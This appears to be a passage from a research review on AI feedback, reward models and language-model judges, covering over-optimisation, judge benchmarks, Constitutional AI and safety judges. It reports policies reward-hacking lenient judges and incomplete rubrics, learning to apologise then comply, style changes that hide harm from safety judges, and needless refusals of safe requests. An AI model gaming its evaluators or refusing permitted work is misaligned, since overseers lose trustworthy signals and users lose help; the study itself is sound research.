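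"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" first trained student models to imitate GPT-3.5, then trained them on preference labels from GPT-4 or Claude. The labels seemed to help, raising most students' win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, by more than 10 percentage points. But students that only imitated GPT-4 matched or beat those that had imitated GPT-3.5 and then trained on GPT-4's labels. Adding GPT-4's labels to GPT-4's demonstrations brought little or no improvement.

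The test should have favoured the labels, because the same judge, using the same prompt, made the labels and scored the results. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the student's own responses limited what it could learn. A label only indicates which of two existing responses is better. If the student's typical response is worse than 60% of possible responses, and the teacher's is worse than only 20%, the student may gain more from copying the teacher than from learning which of its own responses is better.

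The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It concedes that AI feedback may work well when the pairs include strong responses and the labels are good, and it warns against applying its result to human feedback. Also, the developer of the strongest model can't copy a stronger one.

To train a policy to give helpful replies, Lee and colleagues had a model score its own responses, so the judge was exactly the same model that the policy started from. People preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time, before any correction for length. The policy had no better model to learn from, so the scores must have contributed something.

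### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the model scores three responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, its ordering may be perfect, but training will barely move the policy towards the best one. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give the same ordering and move the policy much more strongly.

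*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread as reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses the policy is likely to write. The paper proves that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to train on, while an inaccurate one can be fast if it gives a very high score to a good response.

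One experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong existing reward model as the truth. One of the reward models used for training ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Another ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.63. Training with the first model improved true quality much more slowly. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

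The negative correlation is partly an artefact, because the researchers built the squeezed reward model to make their point. Accuracy also matters more the longer training goes on. With the less accurate reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A second experiment used publicly available reward models. The least accurate one had the highest variance, and the score it gave rose the most, but true quality did not rise to match.

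A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which responses it is tested on. One reward model, trained only on other models' responses, was right on 76% of pairs written by other models but only 59% of pairs written by the policy being trained. It would have looked like one of the better reward models on a public benchmark, but it was a poor one for training the policy. Razin and colleagues also show that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another, so a ranking that ignores the policy can mislead.

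Variance may explain why training with the more accurate reward model led to worse summaries in the PaLM 2 experiment, but this is a guess because the study measured only accuracy.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training a policy against an imperfect score for so long that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Asking people to rate responses at every stage of training would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

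They tried two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n*, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold model's score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

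The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains turn into losses. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at *d* = 2, and the whole gain is gone by *d* = 4.

The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the gold model always marked the response it scored higher as the better one. Over-optimisation still occurred because the small reward models had learned from a limited sample and inaccurately scored responses unlike those in it. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the problem. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. A penalty on the divergence had about the same effect as stopping earlier, though this may depend on the experiment's settings.

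Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement-learning curve fits policies trained directly on preference labels with methods such as DPO, when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the measure of true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

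Aouad and colleagues work out how far a policy can usefully move for a given number of labels. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence allowed. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, the labels cannot support any further gain, and more training risks over-optimisation. The predicted dependence on *M* fitted their experiments well, although they used best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

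The logarithm also helps explain why random label errors do so little harm. Flipping 20% of 300,000 labels leaves the equivalent of about 108,000 good ones, which lowers √(log *M*) by only about 4%, from 3.55 to 3.40. This calculation combines two rough rules, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that a developer with plenty of labels would gain more by removing a bias than by removing noise.

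### Policies trained against AI judges

Over-optimisation has persisted in recent experiments that replace the small reward models of 2022 with language models acting as judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. They trained several policies against each judge and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b.

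Most policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning first eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak before it, but every policy ended up over-optimised. Neither penalising divergence from the starting policy nor giving the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt prevented this.

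The judges' agreement with the gold standard did not predict how the policies trained against them would turn out. On a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 88 without a rubric and 90 with one, and the policies trained against it collapsed both times. A smaller judge that reasoned before scoring had slightly lower agreement, at 86, yet its policies kept improving according to the gold-standard judge. But when the researchers read the output of the highest-scoring of these policies, they found that AI judges can give very high scores to text that does not do the task at all.

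The gold-standard judge was therefore a poor stand-in for true quality. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by using school maths questions with known answers. The policies were small (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), and the judges saw each question and solution but not the correct answer. Averaged over four runs, a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% after, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

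None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge improved accuracy by more than 4 percentage points on average. Wang also ran the same training with the correct answers as the reward, to check whether these policies could learn at all. The larger policy gained about 5 points, so it failed to improve under the judges because of the judges. The smaller one showed no clear gain even with correct answers, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve.

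Better judges stayed more reliable during training, but even the best one got much worse. With a cut-off set to accept 80% of correct answers at the start, a judge with 7 billion parameters wrongly accepted 16% of the smaller policy's incorrect answers before training and 47% later on. For the other judges, the later figure was between 76% and 99%. One wrong answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. An error rate measured before training is a poor predictor of the error rate at the end, because by then the policy has learned to write the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

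Training on rubric-based labels can fail because of the rubric as well as the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that policies exploit hidden biases in the judge, and that they meet a rubric's stated criteria while overall quality falls. A more accurate judge helps with the biases but doesn't fix an incomplete rubric.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how large that second problem can be. The researchers trained a policy on medical questions, using a strong judge to check each rubric criterion. A panel of leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared it with the original policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The judges were equally strong in both comparisons, so most of the reversal probably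 comes from what the rubric omitted, though AI judges' overall verdicts have biases of their own.

Developers can check during training whether the policy is fooling the judge that trains it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the policy's responses every 20 steps, on prompts unlike those used in training. It tracks how much higher the training judge scores the same responses, and how many criteria the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. A growing gap between the judges is a good reason to stop training. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that the policy is improving, because the stronger judge can also be wrong, and a policy that fooled both judges would not produce a gap.

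## Whether newer and larger judges label more accurately

Newer judges are much better than older ones at identifying correct answers, but hardly any better at predicting which of two answers people will prefer. The best evidence comes from Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges from nine companies on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. The table compares successive models from three of those companies. JudgeBench measures correctness, and MT-Bench measures agreement with human votes, excluding ties.

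| Judge | Released | JudgeBench, correct | JudgeBench, kappa | MT-Bench, agreement | MT-Bench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 67% | 0.309 | 83% | 0.451 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75% | 0.487 | 83% | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81% | 0.606 | 84% | 0.457 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 82% | 0.633 | 84% | 0.440 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 92% | 0.782 | 85% | 0.484 |
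| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 84% | 0.603 | 83% | 0.447 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96% | 0.841 | 85% | 0.511 |

In less than two years, the error rate of OpenAI's main models on JudgeBench fell from 33% to 19%. Google's fell from 16% to 4% in one year. On MT-Bench, none of the three companies' models gained more than 2 points of agreement.

The 96% accuracy reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably slightly too high. A judge that is right on 96.4% of pairs should have a kappa of about 0.93, but the reported kappa is 0.841. Ties probably explain the gap, as they did on MT-Bench. The accuracy figure seems to leave out the roughly 5% of pairs that Gemini called a tie. If so, Gemini picked the correct response on about 92% of all pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the other leading judge, did so on about 94%. Both are still much more accurate than GPT-4o.

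### What JudgeBench measures

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses difficult questions that a program can mark: college-level exams, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers discarded the questions it always got right or always got wrong, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They also removed answers that the program had marked wrong only because of their formatting. This left 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

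GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair, so they have much the same style, and a judge can't do well by recognising which model wrote which. But the test is unusually hard for GPT-4o itself, because it contains only questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets wrong.

GPT-4o picked the correct response on 51% of pairs with a plain prompt, and on 57% when prompted to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that flipped a coin each time would score only 25%. Their description of GPT-4o's results as barely better than random guessing is therefore too harsh. This scoring method also explains how several models trained specially as judges could score below 50%, and one as low as 13%.

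Norman and colleagues scored one verdict per pair, so their 67% for GPT-4o is not comparable with the original 57%. A rough conversion is possible. When a swap changes the judge's verdict, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. Such a pair counts as half right on average if the judge gives one verdict, and as wrong if it must be right in both orders. Ignoring ties,

$$\text{two-order score} \approx a - \frac{f}{2}$$

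where *a* is the accuracy of single verdicts and *f* is the share of pairs on which a swap changes the verdict. For GPT-4o-mini, Norman and colleagues found an accuracy of 67.6% and a flip rate of 38%, which gives 48.6%. Tan and colleagues measured 50.0%, so the conversion works well, at least for this model. On the stricter scale, then, GPT-4o scored 57%, GPT-4.1 would score about 66% and GPT-5.4 about 76%, and the two best judges would score above 90%. The progress is not an artefact of easier scoring.

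Norman and colleagues switched off or tightly limited the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly to keep the comparison even. The newer models might have scored higher otherwise. More reasoning helped on the same test in a later version of the JudgeBench paper, where OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 71% at low effort, 77% at medium and 81% at high. Its high-effort score was above the estimate for GPT-5.4, a much newer model that was tested with its reasoning off.

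Every judge also used a single prompt template. GPT-4o gained six points from a better prompt, which suggests that a different template could change the order of judges with similar scores.

The new scores may overstate the judges' accuracy for two reasons. First, JudgeBench has been public since October 2024, so later models may have been trained on its questions, or even its pairs. Second, the mistakes in it were made by GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, Claude's own score fell from 64% to 45%, and GPT-4o's from 57% to 54%. A judge that catches nearly all of GPT-4o's mistakes may therefore miss many of a current model's.

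### Why agreement with people has stalled

MT-Bench scores have barely moved partly because the human votes are noisy. By the earlier formula, if voters are right 80% of the time, each 10-point gain in the judge's correctness adds only 6 points of agreement. But noise can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's judges gained 14.5 points on JudgeBench. If their correctness on MT-Bench had risen as much, their agreement with the human votes would have risen by almost 9 points, but it rose by less than half a point.

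In most MT-Bench pairs, which answer is better doesn't seem to depend on the kind of mistake that newer judges are better at catching. Chatbots from 2023 wrote the answers, only some of the questions have a right answer, and GPT-4o could probably already spot most of the errors. The remaining disagreements would then be mostly about taste, which a judge can't settle by being better at maths.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate such disagreements. They had 21 open-weight judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as directness, detail and factual accuracy. In one pair, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. The first response explains that a language model has no sense of time and offers help with setting an alarm. The second promises to send the reminder. All 21 judges rated the second response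 more direct, and none rated it more open about its limitations. They still split 10 to 11 on which was better, and seven human raters split 3 to 4.

When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 86% of comparisons of individual qualities (excluding two judges with severe position bias). They mostly identified the same differences but weighted them differently. Correctness was an important exception, as judges that preferred different responses agreed on which one had the more correct final answer only 66% of the time.

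Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's assessments of the separate qualities fixed and learned new weights for those qualities from the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with MT-Bench's human votes rose from 62% to 79%, while accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73% to 71%. The judges' assessments on MT-Bench had already covered most of what the voters cared about, but the judges had weighted the qualities differently from the voters. A more capable model won't necessarily match the voters' weights either.

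A developer who picks a judge by its MT-Bench score could therefore choose poorly. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. These MT-Bench ranks mean little because the judges scored so closely, with neighbours in the ranking differing in kappa by 0.006 on average.

### Position, length and formatting

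Newer models do not always have less position bias. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of MT-Bench responses in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins differed from 50%. The gap was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 3.8 for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among OpenAI's main models, it grew from 4.5 points with GPT-4o to 5.3 with GPT-4.1 and 8.3 with GPT-5.4.

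How often swapping the order of the two responses changes the verdict matters more for training labels, because the judge has no stable preference on those pairs. The strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed about 4% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and only 2% on JudgeBench. Most judges changed more verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The median rose from 9% to 17%, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 8% to 25%. Position probably decides the verdict mainly when a judge can't tell which response is better, so a judge that can work out the answers is less affected by it.

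Length bias looks almost gone in the same study. On MT-Bench, the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues conclude that length is now a much smaller practical concern, though they limit the claim to their own prompt and measure.

That correlation is suspiciously low, given that Chen and colleagues could predict 67% of MT-Bench's human votes from surface form alone. If their predictor used length, even unbiased judges that agree with over 80% of those votes should show some correlation with length.

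Newer judges still make mistakes when style conflicts with quality. Cao and colleagues used pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark in which the better response is plain and the worse one is longer and more heavily formatted. Kimi-K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot, chose the better response 84% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 63% and Mistral-Small-24B only 30%. The average was 65%. A policy trained against some of these judges would be rewarded for adding headings and bullet points.

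*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, tested four judges on responses that differed from the originals only in spacing or indentation. On most of the benchmarks, these changes affected the judges' scores more than a complete paraphrase did. But each test used only about ten responses, so this result is only suggestive.

### Harder tests and more recent models

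The third benchmark in Norman and colleagues' comparison, *RewardBench* (2024), has become too easy to distinguish between good judges. It tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses to prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, and 15 of the 21 judges were right more than 90% of the time. Its scores may also no longer predict how useful a reward model is for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training.

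*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so models are less likely to have seen them. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

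When the benchmark came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. They scored 88% and 90% on safety, but only 62% and 42% on judging whether a response followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". A program can check that kind of instruction perfectly, so developers don't need an AI judge for it.

A reward model with only 8 billion parameters, which the company Skywork trained for the purpose, scored 84.1%, beating them both. At least on this test, the right training can evidently make up for a large difference in size.

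More recent models do well on RewardBench 2, but it is hard to tell how much better they are than the 2025 judges. Kimi-K3 scored 94% in Cao and colleagues' tests, which used pairs of responses instead of the benchmark's sets of four. If a judge has an independent 94% chance of preferring the good response to each of three bad ones, it will put the good response first about 83% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because a judge's mistakes on one prompt are probably related. Kimi-K3 is probably ahead of the 2025 judges, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

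In the same study, Kimi-K3 scored 94% on JudgeBench and Llama-4-Scout scored 60%, but on a large set of human votes they scored 70% and 66%. This newer and mostly different group of judges therefore shows the same pattern as Norman and colleagues' results, with large differences between judges on correctness and small ones on preference.

Researchers can also make tests harder by giving judges more to read. *RankJudge* (2026) plants flaws in long conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation and identifies both the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The 21 judges' ratings spanned almost 1,200 points on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 999 times in 1,000. Several models with openly available weights beat leading commercial ones, and rewriting the prompt did not raise a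 middling judge to the level of the best.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) covers tasks in which a model has to call software tools in the right order. When GPT-5 judged one model's work without a reference answer, its verdicts matched a program's 87% of the time on easy tasks, 82% on medium ones and 73% on hard ones. The other five main judges matched the program 69% to 71% of the time on the hard tasks. Pooling easy and hard tasks would have hidden how much accuracy depends on difficulty.

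A strong judge can agree very closely with people when it is given narrow questions and plenty of time to reason. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked whether another model's work met the items on a rubric. It disagreed with human judgements on 3.6% of 941 decisions in one run and 3.4% in another. The two runs disagreed with each other on 3.3%, about as often as either run disagreed with the humans.

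### Whether a larger or newer version is always better

Larger judges label much more accurately, up to a point. Cao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies.

| Parameters (billions) | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2, as pairs | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| 2 | 56% | 67% | 54% |
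| 4 | 81% | 90% | 64% |
| 9 | 81% | 88% | 65% |
| 27 | 88% | 92% | 67% |
| 122 | 88% | 94% | 66% |
| 397 | 86% | 94% | 66% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes before 27 billion parameters, and on human votes most of it comes before 4 billion. The JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 154 pairs, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little. A model with more total parameters isn't necessarily a better judge. But the two largest models use only 10 and 17 billion of their parameters for any one token, which in that sense makes them smaller than the 27-billion model, so the table can't show that size stops helping.

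A July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), reached a similar conclusion by comparing four sizes of the older Qwen3 family and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. It tested each neighbouring pair of versions on three sets of paired responses, making 18 comparisons. Only two showed a significant gain after correction for the number of tests, both between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a benchmark designed to fool judges that rely on appearances, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Increasing the size to 32 billion parameters raised it only to 68%.

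No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it. The largest difference was 2.2 points, which on LLMBar is about 9 of 419 pairs. The releases may still differ in quality, since several gains too small to detect could add up. These were also minor releases aimed at agent tasks, so a developer has no particular reason to expect them to be better judges.

The audit found that the more accurate judges were usually less biased. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32% of LLMBar pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, while the MiniMax models did so on 12% to 15%. Padding a response with harmless filler swayed the smallest Qwen3 model 55% of the time and the MiniMax models about 13% of the time. Even the lower rate does not support the claim that length no longer matters.

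No judge led on every test set. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 led on a broad set of instructions called PandaLM, and Xiaomi's mimo-v2-pro led on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. On PandaLM, the size of the Qwen3 model made almost no difference, with the smallest version scoring 78% and the largest 77%.

Sometimes the newer judge is clearly worse. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges on classifying the accuracy of answers, using roughly 1,800 items. GPT-5.5 scored 97% overall, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94%. But most of their errors fell in one hard subset of about 140 items, where they scored 63%, 57% and 34% respectively. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70% on that subset, and gpt-oss 120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 83%.

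For training, the direction of these errors is as worrying as their number, because a policy can exploit a lenient judge. On the hard subset, Gemini 3.7 Flash was too lenient in 90 of its 93 mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 5 was too lenient in 53 of its 60.

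## Why harmlessness was an easier first case, and where it becomes hard

Harmlessness was an early success for AI labels. In 2022 Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful replies without human labels about harm, using an AI judge far weaker than today's. The judge was good enough because it mostly had to spot openly harmful text, such as a list of shoplifting tips. Even much better judges struggle when a safe request sounds dangerous, or when the developer's rules differ from what the judge learned in training.

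### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would readily explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. To make it harmless, they wrote 16 short principles for each of two training stages, along with some worked examples. They chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and many overlap. Under one, the model picks the less harmful response, and under another, it picks the response that sounds more like something Gandhi or Martin Luther King might say.

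In the first stage, the helpful model answered a prompt written to provoke a harmful reply. The researchers then showed it a randomly chosen principle and asked it to criticise and rewrite its answer. In the wifi example, the model first recommended a hacking app, then noted that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy, and finally advised against it. The researchers repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each of about 183,000 prompts. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

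The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made little difference for large models.

In the second stage, AI feedback training, the model from the first stage writes two responses to each provoking prompt. The judge, a language model with no training as an assistant, receives the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two responses. The probabilities it assigns to the two responses become a soft label. This produced 182,831 labels about harm. The team combined them with 135,296 human labels about helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of the labels. They trained one reward model on the mixture and used it to train the policy. Without the helpfulness labels, a policy could score well by answering "I don't know" to everything.

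### How accurate and how confident the judge was

Bai and colleagues first checked whether language models could pick the better response in 438 pairs that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked. About half came from earlier work and had become too easy, because models chose correctly well over 90% of the time. The other 217 were new and mostly tested subtler harm. In some, the worse response was harmless but evasive.

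Larger models did better on these pairs, and they improved significantly when they reasoned in writing first. The trend suggested that judges with more than 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

The judge's confidence was also informative. A well-calibrated judge is right on about 80% of the pairs where it gives its preferred response a probability of 0.8. This judge came reasonably close, which probably explains why soft labels worked much better than hard ones.

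Written reasoning made the probabilities poorly calibrated. The reasoning usually ended by naming a choice, so the probability that followed was almost 0 or 1. The team fixed this by clamping, which means moving any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and clamping to 40–60% helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

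Clamping drastically reduced the score gap that training aims for. Under the loss function for soft labels, a label of 0.99 pulls the two scores towards a gap of 4.6 points, while a label of 0.6 pulls them towards a gap of only 0.4. On average, training on a label of 0.6 is the same as training on a fully certain label that is flipped at random 40% of the time. The team got better results by keeping the reasoning judge's choice and discarding nearly all the information about its confidence.

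### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers then talked to the trained models and chose between pairs of replies, making about 18,000 comparisons. They found the models trained with AI labels significantly more harmless than those trained with human labels about harm. Having the judge reason first made the trained model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

This comparison favoured the AI labels. The human labels came from an earlier project in which workers chose the more harmless response, and so often rewarded replies like "I can't answer that". For the new test, the team told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one, if both were harmless. The policy trained on human labels was therefore judged by instructions that the earlier workers had not been given.

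The result is good evidence that AI labels are useful, because a developer can rewrite a principle and relabel everything cheaply. It is weaker evidence that the judge recognised harm better than people did.

Policies trained for too long became harsh, or told most people who asked a sensitive question that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team added wording to the principles to discourage preachy and overreactive responses, which seemed to help.

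### Why a weak judge may be enough

The most convincing explanation is that harm is often visible in the text. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on 534 short items, most of them about content such as illegal advice or leaked personal data. The best judge, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, also did well, but only one model with 8 billion parameters or fewer passed the first round of accuracy tests. One person labelled all the items, so the scores depend on that person's view of harm.

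Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared obvious harm with subtler kinds in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They trained reward models of several sizes on AI labels. Even the smaller ones were fairly good at picking the response that four crowdworkers had unanimously called less harmful. Statements expressing traits such as a desire for power or for avoiding shutdown were much subtler. For most of these traits, reward models did well only at 175 billion parameters, not at 52 billion.

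The judge that supplied the labels had 175 billion parameters throughout, so this experiment tested the effect of the reward model's size, not the judge's. It is still the most direct evidence that obvious harm takes less capability to recognise.

Judging everyday harm also takes little specialist knowledge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 194 prompts they wrote using slang or events from after July 2024, which the judges might not know. A judge had to know the new term to tell whether a prompt was safe. A short explanation of the term raised the average F1 score of 13 judges by 0.06, or about 10%. But explanations gave no consistent benefit on prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which required local knowledge, probably because the judges already knew most of those terms.

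Technical harm can be harder to judge. A judge may need to know as much as a chemist to tell whether a laboratory procedure would produce something dangerous, and these tests provide little evidence about such cases.

It is also plausible that recognising a harmful reply is easier than writing a good one, but Constitutional AI did not test this. The model's first answers were harmful because its training had rewarded only helpfulness, so they do not show that it was bad at writing harmless ones. When asked, it could both criticise those answers and write harmless ones.

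Finally, the two responses may differ so plainly that even a poor judge gets the label right, for instance when one complies and the other refuses. Some indirect evidence for this comes from Kundu and colleagues, who got better reward models from pairs written by a 6.4-billion-parameter model than from pairs written by a 175-billion-parameter one, possibly because the smaller model's responses were more varied. If so, labelling should get harder as training succeeds, because a model that has learned to be harmless will mostly produce two acceptable responses that differ in tone.

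### Whether harmlessness is really easier to judge

Rates of agreement between AI judges and people do not clearly support the claim that harmlessness is easier to judge. Lee and colleagues' AI judge agreed with people less often on harmlessness than on summaries, though the summary pairs selected were probably easier.

People's harm labels were probably also noisy, since even a reward model trained on them predicted such labels no better than the judge did. Disagreement among people may therefore have lowered the judge's score more than limitations in the judge itself.

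In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that safety was harder to judge than general quality. They had 11 models from 2023 and 2024 compare 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts written by safety specialists. The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators 62% to 71% of the time. The best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material, but none reached 60% on self-harm.

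These figures are a little unfair to the judges. They could call a tie, which makes agreement harder, and they had neither the training nor the detailed rubric that the annotators received. The gap between topics is still informative, because a refusal is nearly always the right response to a request for abuse material, whereas someone who mentions suicide needs a reply that declines to give methods, shows sympathy and offers useful help.

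People also find this hard. When OpenAI collected human labels on self-harm, some annotators favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that weak judges can tell an openly harmful reply from a plainly harmless one. Ranking two cautious replies may be no easier than judging any other kind of quality.

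### Judges swayed by apologies and style

A judge can get the easy cases right by looking for signs that usually accompany a safe reply, such as an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by adding an apology to the start of a response and changing nothing else. One such response said a chatbot could not answer the request, then supplied the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. A judge comparing the versions with and without the apology should have called a tie.

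GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic version safer, scoring 97 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 100 means always choosing the apology. GPT-4o scored 83 and Claude 3 Haiku scored 67. Cohere's Command R scored −49, meaning it tended to choose the version without the apology. The larger Command R Plus scored −2, so the weakness is not inevitable.

The effect was smaller when judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses shifted its win rate by at most 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the responses shifted it by up to 29. Larger judges agreed with people more often but were not consistently harder to fool.

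The first test may be more worrying for training, because a policy tries many variations on similar responses and can easily discover a small addition that reliably wins. With a judge like GPT-4 Turbo, the policy could learn to apologise and then comply.

Style can also hide harm from judges that rate one response at a time. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes such as a different writing style raised the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks made some judges classify every harmful response as safe.

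Chehbouni and colleagues conclude from such results that safety judges rely on rough proxies for harm, such as whether the response contains a refusal. That seems right for many of the judges tested, although most were fairly unaffected by padding, another superficial change. A developer can't find these weaknesses by measuring how often a judge agrees with people, because in ordinary data most replies that apologize are safe.

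### Needless refusals and rules split into questions

Refusing a safe request is also a mistake, and training a policy to avoid it takes a better judge. "How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, but it contains a violent word. A judge that looks only for signs of danger will reward the policy for refusing to answer.

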